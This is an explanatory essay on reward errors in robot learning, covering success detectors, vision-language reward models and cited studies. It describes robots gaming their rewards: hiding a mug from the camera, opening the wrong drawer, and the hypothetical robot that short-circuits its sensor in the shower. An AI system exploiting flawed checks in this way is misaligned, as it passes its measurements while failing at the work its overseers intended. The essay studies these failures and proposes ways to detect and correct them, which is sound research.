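Physical Intelligence claims that its RECAP-trained robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These results describe how well the robots worked after practice, and do not show that the robots adjusted their weights while they worked.

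To practise during normal work, a robot would need task resets and a way to detect success, which people provide by hand in the laboratory. In both EXPO-FT projects, people reset at least some tasks between attempts, and engineers wrote a separate program to recognise success in each task. In a factory, the next box may arrive automatically, but someone still has to remove a crushed one. A wrong success signal would train the robot towards the wrong result.

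The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers machines that change their behaviour after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the text as corrected in 2023. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must consider the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its "self-evolving behaviour" develops. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

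The regulation also requires an independent assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near. A learned policy that only folds shirts does not need this assessment if a separate, fixed system performs the safety functions.

EXPO-FT's limit on edits would not by itself keep a robot within its permitted space, because the edits can add up. An action filter could enforce the boundary while the policy keeps learning, provided the position measurements are correct.

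## Errors in the signal that says the robot succeeded, from 2017

A robot has to sense its reward, just as it senses the position of a mug. After each lift, a sensor, program or person determines whether the mug is in the gripper, and any of them can be wrong. The finger-gap test that missed thin objects made this kind of error. If a camera gives the wrong position for the mug, failed grasps will reveal the problem, but if the success signal is wrong, the robot may have nothing to check it against.

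### When the ranking survives

Suppose a program, the *success detector*, scores each attempt as 1 or 0. A *false positive* is a failure that gets a 1, and a *false negative* is a success that gets a 0. If e₋ is the share of failures that get a 1 and e₊ is the share of successes that get a 0, a behaviour with a true success rate of p has an observed success rate of

e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)p

If the two error rates are the same for every behaviour and add up to less than 1, the better behaviour still gets the higher score. With error rates of 10 percent each, the pinch that succeeds 80 percent of the time scores 0.74, and the side grasp that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 0.58. If the error rates add up to 1, every behaviour gets the same score, and if they add up to more than 1, the worse behaviour gets the higher score.

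These errors slow learning. The gap between the two grasps shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, and the Lai–Robbins minimum rises from about 110 side grasps in 100,000 attempts to about 190.

Uniform errors can also do harm if the detector scores every step and the attempt ends only when the robot finishes the task. With a discount of 0.9 and the same error rates, finishing immediately earns an expected reward of 0.9. Never finishing earns an expected false reward of 0.1 at every step, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, so the robot maximizes its expected return by never finishing.

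Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct for errors in the success signal when the error rates are known. If e₊ is the chance that a success is read as 0 and e₋ is the chance that a failure is read as 1, they replace an observed 1 with (1 − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋) and an observed 0 with −e₋/(1 − e₊ − e₋). When both rates are 10 percent, the replacements are 1.125 and −0.125. A true success then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average and a failure earns 0, so a robot that never finishes the task gains no reward on average.

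They proved that Q-learning with the corrected rewards converges to the right values. But the corrected rewards vary more, and the upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². That factor is 1.6 when both error rates are 10 percent and 25 when both are 40 percent.

If the error rates are unknown, the program can estimate them by taking a majority vote over repeated scores for the same action in the same state. This works only if the true reward for that action in that state is always the same. Otherwise, a pinch that is scored as a success in 74 percent of attempts could have a true success rate of 74 percent and a perfect detector, or a true success rate of 80 percent and a detector that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

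Wang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated control tasks and Atari games, not on robots. Using estimated error rates, the correction raised the average score on five games by 85 percent when the error rate was 10 percent. At an error rate of 30 percent, the average gain was 81 percent, but the correction lowered the score on Seaquest from 409 to 262.

With more than two possible scores, uniform errors can change the ranking of policies. If a detector reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, a robot that always stops just short of finishing looks better than one that finishes. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach of Wang and colleagues to continuous rewards and covers errors that change which policy appears best. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and models the probability that a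 reward from one interval appears in another.

### When one kind of failure looks like success

Now suppose the robot can hold its closed fingers between the camera and the mug, so that the mug appears to be in the gripper. This always fails, but the detector scores it as a success 70 percent of the time. On every other behaviour, the detector is right 90 percent of the time. A grasp that truly succeeds 60 percent of the time then has an observed success rate of

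0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

so the robot learns to cover the mug. More practice only makes it more certain. A rule that achieves the Lai–Robbins minimum would use the working grasp only about 360 times in 100,000 attempts.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. If the robot covers the mug in 2 percent of the test attempts, the detector's overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 88.8 percent. But the robot made those attempts before training, and training makes the misjudged behaviour more common.

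Exploration makes the robot more likely to find such a behaviour. If one behaviour in 1,000 looks like a success, a robot that tries 1,000 different ones has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. It will then repeat that behaviour because the score is high. Further trials do not shrink this overestimate, as they do Q-learning's chance overestimates. A curiosity bonus could increase the risk because it sends the robot into unfamiliar situations, where a learned detector has had the least training.

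False positives do the most damage early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose the robot succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, and the detector recognises 90 percent of successes but also rewards 10 percent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so about 68 percent of rewarded attempts are failures.

The effect depends on which failures are rewarded. If the robot copies only the rewarded attempts, its success rate rises from 5 to 32 percent. If the 95 rewarded failures are a random mixture, no particular mistake becomes more common relative to the others. But if they are all of one kind, which made up 10 percent of the original attempts, that kind of failure rises to 68 percent of attempts even though the success rate has improved.

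### What the robot can't infer from its rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied errors in the reward signal in general. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it, and the robot receives only the observed reward.

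Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee good results. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors produce the same observations. A robot behaves the same way in both worlds, so its average true rewards in the two add up to 1. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

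The researchers then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states have false rewards, that many states have high true rewards, and that the robot can reach any state and stay there. They compared a learner that maximises the observed reward with one that treats it as evidence and maximises the expected true reward, and found that both can still fail almost completely.

Suppose there are ten states with true rewards from 0.1 to 1, and the sensor may be wrong in two of them. After exploring, the learner settles on the state that looks best. Its observations are consistent with that state having a true reward of 0.1 and the state that looks worst having a reward of 1. If so, the learner gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step. This is a worst case and doesn't predict how often a real robot would fail, but it shows that a learner can do this badly even if it knows that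 errors are rare.

The robot can check the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the robot learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states corrupt the feedback, the robot can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two of the three reports must be correct and the robot can take a majority vote.

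This works when the error depends on the robot's position rather than on the object it is judging. A photograph taken from outside the shower may avoid a short circuit, but three photographs of a toy mug may all show what looks like a real one.

Another proposal, *quantilisation*, has the robot choose at random among high-scoring behaviours instead of always choosing the highest. If 100 behaviours score well and two of them have false scores, a random choice picks a false one 2 percent of the time. If one of those two has the highest score, a robot that always chooses the maximum picks it every time. Quantilisation therefore works well only if good behaviours far outnumber misjudged ones.

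### Reward models that judge from video

Writing a separate success detector for every task takes a lot of work. Many researchers now use a *reward model*, typically a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and estimates how well the robot has done.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models to score whole attempts from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing videos with different instructions or cutting successful attempts short. On 2,831 real-robot attempts with human-checked scores, their models ranked first and fourth among the 22 tested. In training on a real robot, rewards from the larger model led to more successes than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but fewer than those from people.

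They also found that more accurate reward models produced better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports testing a reward model on recorded attempts before using it. However, the comparison measured only how often the policies succeeded, so it could not detect bad behavior that became more common while the success rate rose.

An imprecise reward model can still be useful. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained one to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its estimates were within 0.2 of the reference label only 51 percent of the time, yet it improved a policy that had learned by imitation, both in simulation and in four tasks on real robots. Part of the disagreement comes from the labels, which rest on the assumption that later frames in a demonstration show more progress. The remaining errors may also fall fairly evenly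 across behaviours, in which case they would mostly slow learning down.

Other errors prevent learning altogether. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model to reward a simulated robot for fitting a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut. During training the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

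In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of failure from failures where the reward is merely uninformative. They compared the highest progress that a reward model predicted in each attempt with the highest true reward the robot achieved. If the prediction is high and the true reward is low, the robot has exploited an error. If both are low, the reward model has correctly given the failed attempt a low score, but its scores may be too flat or noisy for the robot to learn how to improve. An uninformative reward wastes robot time, but an engineer can see that the score isn't rising.

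They tested their own model, SOLE-R1, on 40 tasks, including some on a real robot. The robots started with random actions and received no demonstrations or true rewards. With SOLE-R1, the robots succeeded at least 50 percent of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The general models failed mainly because robots exploited the models' errors, while SOLE-R1's failures more often came from uninformative rewards.

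All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for bringing objects close together without finishing the task. SOLE-R1 was trained on poor attempts as well as expert ones, and robots exploited it much less often than a version trained only on expert attempts, with some segments played backwards. Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can still exploit the full model in unfamiliar conditions.

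### The same attempt, described differently

A reward model's score can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In an example from *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a model gave the same attempt a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

The researchers paired 2,390 recorded attempts with 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per attempt. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. In the table, a contradiction means an attempt got a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another. The figures are for paraphrases that describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse.

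| Reward model | Attempts with a contradiction | Average error after averaging over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.97 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 1.02 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 0.97 points |
| RoboReward 8B | 11% | 0.45 points |
| RoboReward 4B | 9% | 0.46 points |

The share of contradictions overstates how often a single rewording changes the verdict, because one odd score among about nine is enough to count as a contradiction. Individual paraphrases reversed the verdict on the original instruction 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 4 percent of the time for the RoboReward models.

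A robot usually trains with one fixed instruction, so an error caused by the instruction's wording can recur in every attempt. Averaging scores over several wordings would reduce that part of the error, but the general models are still off by about one point on a five-point scale after averaging (last column).

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm's success rate rose, but the robot also learned to do the wrong task more often. It had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opened that drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one.

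The researchers started from a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it for 5,040 attempts per run. Some runs used the score from a reward model called Robometer, which received eight frames of each attempt. Others used the simulator's measurement of whether the robot completed the task. The researchers tested the resulting policies from 512 starting conditions, then ran some on a real Franka arm without further training.

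| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |

In simulation, training on Robometer's score produced 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward. On the real arm, the difference was 14 points, give or take about 10. An engineer looking only at the success rate would have concluded that training was working.

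Testing Robometer's accuracy first would not have helped much. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong object. The overall figure was high because five-sixths of the failures were of other kinds, for which Robometer scored the success higher about 91 percent of the time.

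Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the starting policy. At the optimum,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β means stronger training. On average, successes scored 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. This implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt got the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 percent. The other failures would fall from 69 to 47 percent. The measured changes were similar.

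A misjudged failure can therefore become more common if it outscores the attempts it can replace, even if success scores higher. The researchers applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the decoy was in that position. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

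### How well the remedies work

Combining sensors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each report success on 90 percent of successful attempts and 10 percent of failed ones, and their errors are independent. If the robot gets a reward only when both report success, it gets one for 81 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, the share of failures among rewarded attempts falls from 68 percent with one detector to 19 percent with both.

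A position sensor on the middle drawer would have been more useful than a second reward model. RoboReward gave wrong-object failures the same average score as successes, 0.95, so both models made the same kind of mistake, which the sensor would have avoided.

People can check for such mistakes before training starts. In the method proposed by Luo and colleagues, the starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, and a person labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, the method predicts that training will make those failures more common. The predictions were correct in all nine studies in which the researchers applied the method, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. The method used between 120 and 512 attempts, or about two to nine hours of robot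 time at one minute per attempt.

This check covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to count. It will miss the robot covering the mug if that first happens during training, so people also need to watch attempts as training proceeds. Twenty randomly chosen attempts will almost certainly include a bad habit that occurs in a quarter of attempts, but they have only an 18 percent chance of including one that occurs in 1 percent. Checking high-scoring attempts should find exploited errors sooner than checking random ones. The person checking also needs a different view from the camera's, because a mug hidden from the camera could otherwise be hidden from them too.

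Demonstrations can help to correct a reward model. Gumbsch and colleagues used between three and ten of them to improve the instruction given to the model. They cut each demonstration into clips that ended at different points, so most clips showed an unfinished task. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and the program kept the versions with the highest value of

share of unfinished clips recognised + 0.01 × share of finished clips recognised

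The small weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives the priority, which is reasonable early in training. If the earlier detector rewarded only 1 percent of failures but missed half of the successes, the share of failures among rewarded attempts would fall from 68 to 28 percent. But an instruction that makes the model always answer "failure" scores 1.00, which is higher than the score for an instruction that recognises 99 percent of unfinished clips and half of the finished ones. The researchers therefore ran the search several times from different starting points.

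The improved instructions led to better policies on simulated tasks and let a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot. However, clips from successful demonstrations mainly show one kind of failure, a task not yet finished, so they would be unlikely to reveal that the model also rewards the wrong drawer.

In a simulator, engineers can remove the false reward more directly. After each drawer attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the images again, and gave the new images to Robometer. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training then raised success to 31 percent and left wrong-object failures at 16 percent, almost the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, the resulting policy opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved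 didn't work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

A robot that practises on hardware can't recreate a scene exactly, so it depends more on fresh evaluation. That evaluation has to use a measurement that the training reward did not use and count each kind of failure separately. In the drawer experiment, even a perfect measurement of success would not have revealed the growing habit.

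Engineers also have to retest the success detector as conditions change. Suppose a new lamp raises the detector's false negative rate from 10 to 40 percent. The pinch's observed success rate falls from 0.74 to 0.50, although the grasp works as well as before. A change-detection program would raise an alarm and might erase a good policy. An engineer could find the real cause by placing a mug in the gripper by hand 20 times. Under the new lamp, the detector would miss about eight of these known successes instead of the expected two.
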